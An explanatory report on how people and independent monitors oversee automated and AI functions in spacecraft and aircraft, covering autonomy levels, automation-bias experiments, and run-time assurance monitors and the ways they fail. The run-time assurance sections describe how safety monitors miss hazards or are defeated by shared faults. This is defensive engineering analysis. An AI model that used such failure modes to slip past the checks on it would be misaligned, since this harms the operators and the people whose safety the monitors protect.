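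Because of the signal delay, people on the ground can't decide in time what to do about a rock just ahead, a descent or an engine that is firing in the wrong direction. They can still make decisions that can wait, such as the next day's route or how to repair a spacecraft that is already stable. They can also approve limits in advance, such as the area in which a rover may drive and the conditions under which it must stop.

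When the Sun lies between Earth and a distant spacecraft, it can interrupt communication for days. ECSS notes that deep-space missions are typically expected to continue normal operations without ground contact for ten days longer than the longest such interruption.

### The European levels of spacecraft autonomy

ECSS defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. The last column of the table below lists what people still have to approve at each level.

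| Level | What the spacecraft does | What people approve |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows real-time control from the ground, with limited onboard protection | Individual actions as they happen |
| E2 | Carries out a schedule that the ground prepared | The whole schedule in advance |
| E3 | Adapts to events, using onboard procedures | The procedures and what triggers them |
| E4 | Changes its own plan to reach a goal | The goal and the limits |

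Perseverance's December drives combined two of these levels. The rover followed waypoints sent from the ground, as at E2, and AutoNav steered it between them, which is closer to E3.

Claude's involvement does not change the level, because Claude did its work on Earth. The scale describes how much a spacecraft can do without help from the ground, regardless of whether a person or an AI on the ground wrote the plan. A mission could have an AI write and transmit every schedule, with nobody checking, and still be at E2. EASA's levels for aircraft would reflect the lack of human checking, because they depend on how much authority a person keeps. Anyone judging the role of AI in a space mission therefore needs to know who approves the plans as well as the mission's autonomy level.

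ECSS does keep people in charge in other ways. Operators on the ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, and the spacecraft must report every significant action it takes autonomously. The spacecraft may enter safe mode by itself, but the operators control its recovery.

### Who decides when a satellite should dodge

Signal delay is negligible for satellites in low Earth orbit, so people could in principle approve every manoeuvre, but the number of decisions makes this difficult.

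SpaceX (2026) reports in a filing to the US Federal Communications Commission that its Starlink satellites made 207,152 collision-avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives a total of 148,696 for the previous six months, so the number rose by 39%.

The total is high partly because SpaceX moves its satellites to avoid very small risks. It generally acts when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, and it gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000. If every encounter had been exactly at SpaceX's threshold, ignoring all 207,152 of them would have caused an average of 0.06 collisions. The real risk depends on how far above the threshold the encounters were, which SpaceX does not report. But almost all the manoeuvres would have turned out to be unnecessary. The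 policy can still be sensible, because a small change of orbit is minor compared with a collision that destroys two satellites and leaves debris in the path of others.

An operator that requires human approval typically has analysts study each serious warning, contact the other satellite's operator if necessary, and approve a burn if the risk is high enough. This is practical at the industry's threshold because far fewer encounters call for a decision than at SpaceX's. At SpaceX's threshold, reviewing each manoeuvre for ten minutes would take about 35 full-time staff. A large company could hire them, so the workload alone doesn't rule out human approval. But if the reviewers only compared the same estimate with the same threshold, they would add delay and very little safety.

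People can instead approve the rule and let software apply it. SpaceX states in its filing that its satellites manoeuvre when the risk passes the threshold, but not whether the calculation runs on board or how often a person reviews a decision. The filing also can't show whether automated decisions produce better results than human ones. SpaceX notes that few other operators have to report their manoeuvres, so there are no comparable figures.

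A person would be most useful when the data are wrong. SpaceX has received predicted paths from other operators that were physically implausible, including some that would take a satellite in a stable orbit back into the atmosphere. Other predictions came with unrealistically small margins of error, which can make a dangerous encounter look safe. An automatic check could reject an impossible path, but a believable path with a false margin of error could mislead both software and human reviewers.

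Two satellites that both manoeuvre to avoid a collision could move into each other's path. Satellites have no universal equivalent of the coordination between TCAS units on aircraft, so operators make arrangements among themselves. When another operator's satellite passes through the orbits that Starlink uses, that operator is usually responsible for manoeuvring until shortly before the encounter, when SpaceX takes over. SpaceX still has time to act if the other satellite fails to move, and neither operator needs to approve the other's decisions.

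This works only if the operators can reach each other. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often don't share their contact details or their satellites' predicted paths. If SpaceX can't reach an operator about a high-risk encounter, it moves its own satellite.

### AstroForge's plan to fly without ground commands

AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to fly a whole mission without commands from the ground. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) describes two planned flights. AstroForge's Solo system would first run in *shadow mode* on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2, processing live data and recording its decisions without carrying them out. Solo would then control a second spacecraft, Autonomy-1, in Earth orbit in early 2027. Autonomy-1 would send data to the ground but receive no commands after separating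 from its rocket.

AstroForge's *Odin't* describes how trouble with ground stations disrupted the most valuable period of contact with its Odin spacecraft, which the company lost in 2025. The first signal reached the team seven hours into the mission, through an amateur radio operator in Germany with a 22-metre dish. Fifteen hours in, controllers were still trying to send commands while dealing with problems at the ground stations. A spacecraft that can look after itself depends less on such contact, although software can't replace a dead battery or a broken radio.

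Shadow mode lets a team find disagreements between an AI function and the controllers without any risk to the spacecraft. If Solo's plan fires the engine and the controllers' plan doesn't, the team can investigate, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which plan was right. Because the spacecraft always follows the controllers, the team also can't see where a series of Solo's own decisions would have led. For example, a small pointing error that Solo would have made on the first day never causes a power shortage on the third. A quiet flight may also include few of the emergencies in which Solo's decisions would matter most.

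Autonomy-1 would test those consequences. Earth orbit is a much safer place for a first attempt than deep space, because controllers could respond within seconds whenever the spacecraft was in contact with a ground station. But this depends on whether AstroForge keeps a working command link in reserve, which would give controllers a veto even though they plan not to use it. Without that link, they could only watch. ECSS's standard would require one, because the ground must be able to switch off each autonomous function.

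The schedule has since become uncertain. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* gives a launch date in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the company finished assembling the spacecraft by June. According to isstracker.pl's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft*, it was due to share a rocket with IM-3, Intuitive Machines' lunar lander. But in November, Intuitive Machines was aiming to launch IM-3 in March or April 2027, as Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* reports. Unless DeepSpace-2 gets another ride, the shadow-mode test must wait until then. If Autonomy-1 keeps its early-2027 date, AstroForge may have to decide whether to give Solo full control before it has any results from that test.

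## How often people catch a machine's errors

Requiring a pilot or ground controller to approve a machine's proposals protects a vehicle only if that person notices the bad ones. In experiments, people have often missed them, even when the correct information was on the same screen.

A review can fail in several ways, and each needs its own remedy. The reviewer may check the proposal but lack the information to see what is wrong, which a better display can help with. They may not check it at all, in which case a better display won't help. They may have doubts but agree because there is no time to settle them. Or they may reject good advice, which can be as dangerous as accepting bad advice if another aircraft is approaching.

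### What happened when students got an automated aid

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Each student flew a simple simulation on a desktop computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button if a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

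There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right 88 times, failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked them could have caught every mistake.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without it |
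|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events that the aid got right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Psychologists say a person makes an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and a *commission error* when they follow a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it or despite evidence against it. An approval gate gives a person the chance to prevent commission errors, but it can do little about omissions because it holds only the actions the AI function proposes. For example, if the AI never suggests diverting around a storm, the pilot has nothing to approve or refuse.

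The students followed the aid even though they knew it could be wrong. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task made more errors. Telling reviewers that an AI can be wrong is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them catch its mistakes.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid also did better overall, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on how serious the resulting errors are. Five more correct responses in 100 would not make up for one wrong instruction that led a crew to shut down a healthy engine.

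The students had no flying careers or lives at stake, and a certified aircraft system should fail much less often than this aid did. Professional pilots also know their instruments far better, but their experience does not seem to make them immune to automation bias. Skitka reports that a companion simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center also found it in two-pilot crews.

Earlier work on *complacency*, meaning too little monitoring of automation that seems to be working, suggests that how well people catch failures depends heavily on what else they have to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. This is encouraging for a spacecraft team that can assign someone only to review a plan, but much less so for a pilot who is also flying, navigating and talking on the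 radio.

### Faults that set off no alarm

A more recent experiment used airline pilots and a realistic simulator, although it tested an ordinary autopilot instead of AI advice. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) exposed 20 pilots to two faults that developed gradually and triggered no warning. One was an engine losing power over a minute, and the other was ice building up and pushing the nose upwards. Each pilot faced both faults once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The researchers asked the pilots to call out anything unusual but told them that the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism.

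With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. The autopilot corrected for the ice, so the aircraft stayed level and the main visible clue was the control column creeping forward. On average, pilots noticed the problem about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

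Pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds whether or not they were using autopilot. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 spotted it from an engine gauge, possibly because they could give the instruments more attention. Automation does not always make people worse at noticing faults, and here it seems to have mattered whether the fault showed on a display.

In the icing run on autopilot, pilots who kept their hands on the control column also tended to notice the problem earlier. Two of these 13 pilots noticed it only at the stall, compared with six of the seven who didn't keep their hands on the column. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Even so, the result raises concern about newer aircraft whose controls do not move with the autopilot.

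Noticing a fault is also easier than explaining it. Only six pilots named icing as a plausible cause, while others suspected a jammed control surface or shifting cargo. The pilots were unfamiliar with the aircraft type, which probably made the cause harder to identify. But a pilot who can tell that something is wrong without knowing the cause may refuse a proposal and not know what to do instead.

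An AI function could hide a fault the way the autopilot did. If it compensates for a failing sensor or a sticking valve with a series of small corrections, each one may look reasonable to the person approving it, and the pattern may become obvious only when the AI can no longer compensate.

### Workload, trust and long runs of correct advice

Busy people seem more likely to do what a machine suggests. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 military aviators on simulated flying tasks, with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators followed its prompts more often when they rated their workload as higher. This is a correlation, but it is plausible because checking takes effort, and busy people have less to spare. Time pressure probably has a similar effect, since a pilot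 with only a few seconds to respond, as with some TCAS advisories, may have to choose between checking and acting in time.

The aviators scored higher when they used the automation more, even though it was often wrong, but they did not feel less busy. Skitka's students also found the task equally hard with and without the aid. So a designer can't assume that automating part of a pilot's work will free the attention needed to check the automation.

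The aviators' stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. With only 17 people, the experiment could have missed a modest link, but the result is a reason to be careful with surveys. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 220 pilots that asked how much they trusted AI to assist with their tasks. About 52% said they trusted it, 19% said they did not, and the rest were neutral. These answers may not predict which pilots would check the AI's proposals, since even a sceptical pilot might approve a bad one on a busy approach.

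A machine's errors can be harder to notice when it is usually reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reports an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that sometimes became less accurate without warning. They were less likely to report a small drop if the aid had started at 90% accuracy than if it had started at 75%.

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, from 10 to 15 in every 100 decisions, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it by a fifth, from 25 to 30. People were worse at noticing the larger relative increase in errors. They got better with more time, but the experiment lasted only 100 trials, and AI functions in aircraft would need to be far more reliable than this aid. If an AI function's error rate doubled from one in 1,000 proposals to two, a reviewer might see thousands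 of proposals before having any reason to suspect a change.

### Whether it helps to show the AI's reasons

Designers often hope that people will catch more errors if the AI explains itself. Studies of air traffic controllers offer some support for this, but most did not measure whether explanations helped people catch errors.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students close to finishing their training. Software proposed ways to keep simulated aircraft apart, sometimes with a heat map as an explanation. Recordings of brain activity indicated that the heat map reduced mental workload, and participants were more willing to use the software when it came with the heat map. Both effects held regardless of expertise.

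Lower workload could leave people more attention for checking an AI's proposals. But greater willingness to use the AI is good only if people still reject its bad advice. Explanations that make every proposal more persuasive, including the wrong ones, could weaken human approval as a safeguard. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes by measuring only workload and acceptance.

A second study shows how an explanation can expose a mistake. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes evaluations in which controllers watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage simulated airspace. The display marked the other aircraft that an agent treated as relevant to its decision. The controllers saw that Hawk was allowing for a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, and objected that the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, the faster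 aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles.

The explanation helped because it was a specific claim that the controllers could check against their own knowledge. But Hawk's mistake was being too cautious, which is less dangerous than overlooking a conflict. The controllers were also probably more critical than they would be on an ordinary shift, because the researchers had asked them to comment on the agents' behaviour as they watched. The evaluation was qualitative and does not report how often the controllers caught errors.

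Explanations also take time to read. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that controllers benefit most from an explanation when they disagree with the AI or have to document a decision, and that explaining advice they already agree with may only add to their workload. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) also favour short, practical reasons. They used workshops with expert controllers to work out when to show these reasons.

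Limiting explanations to cases where the controller and the AI disagree works only if the controller has formed their own opinion. Someone who reads the AI's answer first may never do so. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, 2024) reports that recent research suggests people rely on AI inappropriately partly because many systems present a finished recommendation and do not help with the rest of the decision. As an alternative, Zhang examines supporting pilots continuously while they work out where to divert.

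A stricter version would ask the pilot to choose an airport before seeing the AI's choice. Any disagreement would then be obvious, and the pilot could ask for the AI's reasons. This takes longer, so it suits a diversion with half an hour of fuel to spare much better than an evasive turn. It also won't help if the pilot and the AI rely on the same faulty weather report.

Showing the AI's uncertainty could direct a reviewer's attention to the proposals that most need it, but only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. If it is wrong about a runway and the display shows "98% certain", the error will be harder to catch.

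Better evidence may come from the European JARVIS project, which tested a digital cockpit assistant with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that each pilot flew three simulated phases of flight with and without the assistant, while researchers tracked their eye movements. This tracking could help distinguish a pilot who never looked at the relevant instrument from one who looked and misunderstood it. The team was still analysing the data when CORDIS published its account.

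### Training, accountability and a second reviewer

Several obvious remedies have done little in experiments. Skitka tested three of them in a second study with 144 students. Of these, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. Each student received one of three kinds of training, and the aid again gave six wrong instructions.

| What the training covered | Wrong instructions followed, of six |
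|---|---|
| Students *could* check the aid's instructions | 3.84 (64%) |
| Students *must* check them | 3.31 (55%) |
| Students must check them, and people tend to rely on such aids too much | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the training about automation bias made a statistically clear difference. It did not reduce omission errors, and students who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction, so it gave no clue about which ones were wrong, and it had no measurable effect.

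Adding a second person made no measurable difference either. This is weak evidence against having a second reviewer, because the "co-pilots" shared the pilot's screen and had to solve 75 multiplication problems at the same time. Someone who reviews a plan separately, with different information and no competing task, might do much better.

Accountability and financial incentives may do little to make people check a machine's work more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance; the pilots were trained on modern electronic cockpits. In a study outside aviation, covered in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to AI advice cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9% because they trusted its wrong answers. The share willing to say "I don't know"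 fell from 44% to 3%, and financial incentives barely helped.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, a 2025 study of simulated air traffic control, concludes that adding a simpler aid to a more advanced one could help people when the advanced aid fails, but could make matters worse if the simpler aid fails too. A common-cause failure can make both displays wrong while their agreement still reassures people.

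### Ten unsafe proposals in 10,000

The effect of human review depends on how rare unsafe proposals are. In an invented example, an AI function makes 10,000 proposals, of which 10 are unsafe. A reviewer catches 70% of the unsafe ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the safe ones.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Safe proposals | About 200 | About 9,790 | 9,990 |

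The reviewer prevents seven hazards and misses three. They also refuse about 200 safe proposals, so only about one refusal in 30 is justified. The needless refusals are well worth accepting if each adds only a few minutes of flying, but if each delays an escape from an approaching aircraft, together they could do more harm than the seven correct refusals prevent.

The example also shows why it is hard to stay vigilant. A reviewer who handles 50 proposals a day would see an unsafe one about once every 20 working days. They would later find that nearly every proposal they refused had been safe, and so would learn to refuse fewer. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for the careful reviewer. An employer that judged reviewers by their overall accuracy, or by how rarely they delayed the work, would rate the person who read nothing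 above the careful reviewer.

Even a good reviewer adds less protection than aviation's safety targets require. A reviewer who catches 70% of unsafe proposals reduces the hazards by a factor of about three, but the targets require failures to be 100 times rarer at each step up the severity scale. A single reviewer would have to catch 99% of unsafe proposals to achieve that reduction.

If two reviewers each caught 70% of hazards and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about one of the ten hazards. If either could refuse a proposal on their own, they would also reject almost 400 safe ones. But reviewers who look at the same misleading display are likely to miss the same hazards, and a second reviewer then adds much less.

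The catch rate is hard to measure for the same reason. If a reviewer catches seven of ten unsafe proposals, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. The operator might also never learn about the three the reviewer missed, because an unsafe action doesn't always cause an accident.

If a team planted 100 unsafe proposals in a simulator and reviewers caught 70, the plausible range for their true catch rate would be about 60% to 79%. People who see frequent errors or know they are being tested may look harder than usual. Planted errors should therefore be rare and realistic, which makes the test slow and expensive.

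Tests should also vary the quality of the AI. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses used AI predictions to judge which patients would need urgent care. The researchers argue that organisations should test people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. A trial in which the AI is nearly always right measures how well people use good advice but gives little evidence of whether they would reject bad advice.

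### Problems that only a person noticed

People also rescue situations that the designers did not foresee, and an experiment that counts only missed errors leaves out these rescues. There is evidence that they happen, but most of it is descriptive.

*Trustworthy AI* (2025) uses observations of UK air traffic controllers and interviews with them to describe how they successfully handle "normal, natural troubles" every day. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* makes a similar case for a second human pilot, who may notice early signs of oxygen deprivation or a stroke in a colleague. Neither gives a rate of rescues to compare with the rate of missed errors.

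In tests, Merlin's pilots took over on two of their 41 Alaskan landings, or about 5%. In the Delft simulator, Van Den Eijkel and colleagues found that pilots eventually noticed every fault without any alarm, and correctly diagnosed every engine failure. These samples are too small to show how often people would prevent an accident in service, and nobody knows what would have happened on the two landings if the pilots had done nothing.

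Service records are also hard to use. Investigators study accidents in detail, but a controller who corrects a problem may leave no report, so the records probably undercount successful interventions. But some interventions that seemed to prevent an accident may have been unnecessary. Operators could get a better estimate by recording every human intervention and simulating what would have happened without it.

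People can also correct a machine more easily when they have information it lacks. JPL's engineers had such information when they corrected Claude's route, as did Merlin's crew when their aircraft drifted in a crosswind that the weather station had missed. If the crew had only been approving the landing from a remote screen showing the station's report, they would have had no reason to refuse.

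## How an independent monitor takes control from an AI

People miss some unsafe proposals, and a pilot sometimes has no time to review one. With run-time assurance (RTA), a monitor can check every command in a fraction of a second and hand control to a simpler system if a command is unsafe. Engineers used this arrangement long before neural networks could fly aircraft.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

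In 1998 Seto and colleagues proposed the *Simplex architecture*, which gives a system two controllers. The first performs well but is hard to verify, so a lower-performing controller that engineers can trust takes over if the first brings the system close to a dangerous state. The architecture was originally meant to let engineers upgrade control software while the system kept running. In 2001 Lui Sha summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and applied it to aerospace.

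*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, reports that researchers at the US Air Force's laboratory adopted the term "run time assurance" in 2013, and that a 2015 study extended the idea from flight controls to route guidance and planning missions for a whole fleet. The standards organisation ASTM International published the first standard for run time assurance, F3269-17, in 2017. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, credit a NASA drone project with prompting it.

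The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The first edition covered the flight of unmanned aircraft. The second is still mainly for drones, but engineers can also apply it to a single system inside an aircraft, such as an engine. It allows a person to replace either the AI function or the trusted backup. In a fighter with automatic ground collision avoidance, for example, the pilot replaces the AI function, and the layer keeps the pilot within limits.

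### Following one command

Suppose a survey drone is flying at 20 metres per second, and its AI function commands a right turn that would take the drone out of its permitted area. The standard places four components between that command and the flight controls.

The *input manager* checks the data that the other components use. Some of the data may come from unassured sensors, so the input manager compares independent measurements with each other and with what the drone can physically do. If the position receiver shows the drone jumping 200 metres in a second, the input manager should reject the reading.

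The *safety monitor* compares the drone's state with a trigger threshold, which lies inside the real boundary to leave the drone room to turn. ASTM counts any crossing of the real boundary as a failure of the RTA system, even if the drone comes straight back. A monitor may watch only the drone's movement, but one that also reads the AI function's commands can react before the drone begins a commanded turn.

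The *switch* lets only one source of commands through at a time. When the monitor selects the recovery function, the switch cuts off the AI function, so the flight controls never receive two contradictory commands.

The *recovery function* then turns the drone back or makes it hover or land. It can be very crude because it doesn't have to finish the survey. DLR's experimental cargo drone ALAADy simply ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which keeps it from reaching places where people live.

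ASTM's 2017 edition had designers add up the delays in processing the sensor data, making the decision and starting the recovery, and then add the time for the manoeuvre itself. If the three delays total half a second, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers ten metres before it begins to turn. The trigger threshold has to allow for that distance, the turn, and errors in the measured position.

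Some designs replace only part of the AI's command. A safety filter would make the drone's turn just shallow enough to stay inside the boundary. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues describe a different design for a system that warns of nearby aircraft and suggests how to avoid them. This design has no separate recovery function. If the monitor cannot confirm another aircraft's altitude, for instance, it could block advice to climb or descend but still allow advice to turn. If none of the data is reliable, the monitor can silence the system. That is acceptable in their example because the pilot is flying in clear weather and can look outside.

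### Which parts engineers must assure

Under the ASTM standard, the AI function doesn't need any assurance. The four components around it must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets for the AI function's job. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that all four need level A if a wrong command could be catastrophic. The flight controls that carry out the recovery must also be trustworthy, because a correct command to turn back has no effect if the control surfaces don't move.

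Developers like this arrangement because they can retrain the AI function without recertifying everything else. But the minimum assurance the AI function itself needs is disputed. Fenn and colleagues, as described earlier, read current practice as requiring level C for a function behind a level A safeguard. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that RTA should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

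Even well-assured components can leave some operating conditions unprotected. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a test of *coverage*, which requires every condition where the AI function may operate to have a monitor that can detect the AI's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If a drone's only recovery is to land at once, it has no coverage over a lake. The engineers must either give it another recovery, such as flying back to shore, or forbid it to fly there. The safety layer therefore limits where even a very capable AI can be used.

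### What it takes to be independent

According to Ancel (2022), run-time assurance (RTA) relies on a monitor that is simpler and better assured than the system it watches, and independent of it. NASA has tried this on small drones, with a layer that runs separately from an unassured commercial autopilot. Ancel (2024) reports more than 100 flight experiments. In the early ones, the layer only recorded the avoidance manoeuvres it would have made, much like the shadow mode that AstroForge plans for its spacecraft.

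A separate box labelled "monitor" may not be independent. The table lists five things engineers can separate, along with faults that may still get through.

| What engineers separate | What this protects against | What may still affect both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One wrong reading misleads both | Jamming that blocks both satellite receivers |
| Processors | A crash of the AI's computer stops the monitor | A power failure |
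| Code | One programming error appears in both | A map or software library that both use |
| Teams | One engineer's misunderstanding enters both | A mistake in the requirements given to both teams |
| Assumptions | One false belief about the world defeats both | A danger that nobody thought of |

A monitor's assumptions are the hardest thing to keep separate from the AI's. Suppose one team trains a drone's AI to avoid obstacles on a map, and another team builds a monitor with a different computer, different code and its own copy of the map. Neither will steer the drone away from a crane that went up last week and isn't on the map. A monitor with a simple distance sensor might detect the crane, because it doesn't assume that the map is complete.

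In real designs, the monitor and the AI usually share at least one component. For flights on a 115-pound drone, NASA planned to run its safety software on a separate processor but send the recovery manoeuvres through the drone's existing autopilot, as Hook and Skoog's diagrams show. The team therefore didn't have to build new flight controls, but an autopilot failure could stop both the AI function and the recovery from working.

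NASA's work on taxiing has a similar weakness in its data. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* describes a neural network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centre line. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position and relies on signals from the network, the navigation system and other parts of the aircraft. If those signals are wrong but consistent with each other, the monitor may accept them.

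A second sensor can help even if it isn't fully independent. Many aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, but a broadcast can be wrong, and an attacker can fake one. The aircraft-avoidance design that Torens and colleagues describe checks the broadcast against a second sensor, which sends a signal to the other aircraft and uses the reply. Among other conditions, the two distances must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile and the two altitudes to within 200 feet, and the system must repeat the check every ten seconds. This makes a false position much harder to pass off as real. But the second sensor measures only distance and direction and gets the altitude from the other aircraft's reply, so a faulty altimeter on that aircraft could make both altitudes wrong by the same amount.

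Using several different kinds of safety layer reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a proposed test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. A safety filter would adjust the network's commands to prevent a collision. If the aircraft still left a restricted range of flight conditions, the test aircraft's own protection would switch off both the network and the filter. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The pilot's judgement would not rely on the other layers' code, but formation flight leaves a person little time to react.

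### How the layer can fail

In the same analysis, engineers consider whether each control action could be dangerous if it happens when it shouldn't, doesn't happen when it should, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. They can check a monitor's interventions the same way.

The most obvious failure is a *missed hazard*. The monitor may have bad data, or engineers may not have set a limit for that danger. They can test for some missed hazards by deliberately making the AI perform badly. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing test with poorly trained networks, including one that had learned only from morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft when they predicted that it would stray too far from the centre line. This is a good way to test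 a monitor many times quickly, but straying from a painted line is one of the easier dangers to measure.

A *needless intervention* is one made when there is no danger. It may delay a taxiing aircraft by only a few seconds, but a sudden climb could put an aircraft in another's path. ASTM's 2017 edition also warned that false alarms undermine users' confidence. A crew that distrusts the monitor may turn it off, if the design allows this, and lose its protection when there is real danger.

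The opposite problem is a *late switch*. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not broken a limit yet, but no driver or computer can save it. A monitor has to act while a safe way out still exists, because waiting until the limit is reached will always be too late.

Even if the switch is on time, the recovery may be *inadequate*. A drone with ice on its wings may turn more widely than its designers expected and cross the boundary. Some monitors calculate the recovery path during flight to decide when to intervene. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that small errors matter more as this predicted path gets longer, so a long, gentle recovery can be harder to guarantee than a short, abrupt one.

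The layer must also avoid handing control back unsafely. Suppose the recovery function turns the drone away from the boundary and returns control as soon as the drone is safe. The AI function is still set to photograph the same field, so it turns the drone towards the boundary again. Control may then alternate rapidly between the two functions, which engineers call chattering, and each change can jolt the aircraft and wear its controls. He and Schumann use explicit rules against repeated switching and make the transition gradual.

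A designer can also *latch* the recovery, so that it stays in control until the drone meets a stricter condition, such as being 200 metres inside the boundary. In some cases the AI function should not get control back. ASTM's 2017 edition allowed a recovery to last until the end of the flight, and suggested that repeated recoveries on one mission may mean the AI function isn't working properly.

Finally, a common-cause failure can make the AI function issue a dangerous command and stop the layer from correcting it.

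### How a shared fault changes the odds

In an invented example, an AI function issues an unsafe command once per 1,000 flight hours. The layer fails to correct one in every 10,000 of these commands. If the two failures are independent, the rate of uncorrected unsafe commands is:

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours.

Now suppose the AI function and the monitor share a position sensor. Once in a million hours, the sensor gives a wrong position that leads the AI function into danger and keeps the monitor from detecting the danger. Because the same fault defeats both, its rate adds directly to the overall failure rate instead of being multiplied by the monitor's chance of failing.

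| Design | Independent failures, per hour | Shared fault, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared sensor | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Shared sensor | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Shared sensor, layer ten times more reliable | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Original layer, plus a check that catches 99% of the sensor's faults | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The shared sensor accounts for about 91% of the total. Making the layer ten times more reliable reduces the total by only 8%, whereas checking the sensor reduces it by 90%. Adding a second, different sensor could therefore help much more than spending years perfecting the monitor's code.

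Even the best of these designs would not meet the requirement for potentially catastrophic failures, which must occur less than once in a billion hours. To meet it without changing the AI function, the layer could fail no more than once in a million demands, and shared faults would have to add almost nothing to the total failure rate.

Failures can also coincide when nothing is shared. Perhaps 1% of the AI function's unsafe commands come in severe icing, when the aircraft handles strangely, and the recovery manoeuvre fails one time in ten in the same conditions. This alone gives:

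10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

That is as bad as sharing a sensor, even though no component has broken. A layer's average failure rate is therefore misleading if the AI function tends to go wrong in the conditions where that layer is weakest.

If retraining makes the AI function issue unsafe commands ten times as often, the layer has ten times as many chances to fail, and the rate of independent failures rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. The developers may not have to certify the layer again, but they do have to check that the AI function hasn't become worse. Needless interventions also add risk. If the layer makes one every 100 hours, and one in 100,000 of them causes an accident, that adds another 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour.

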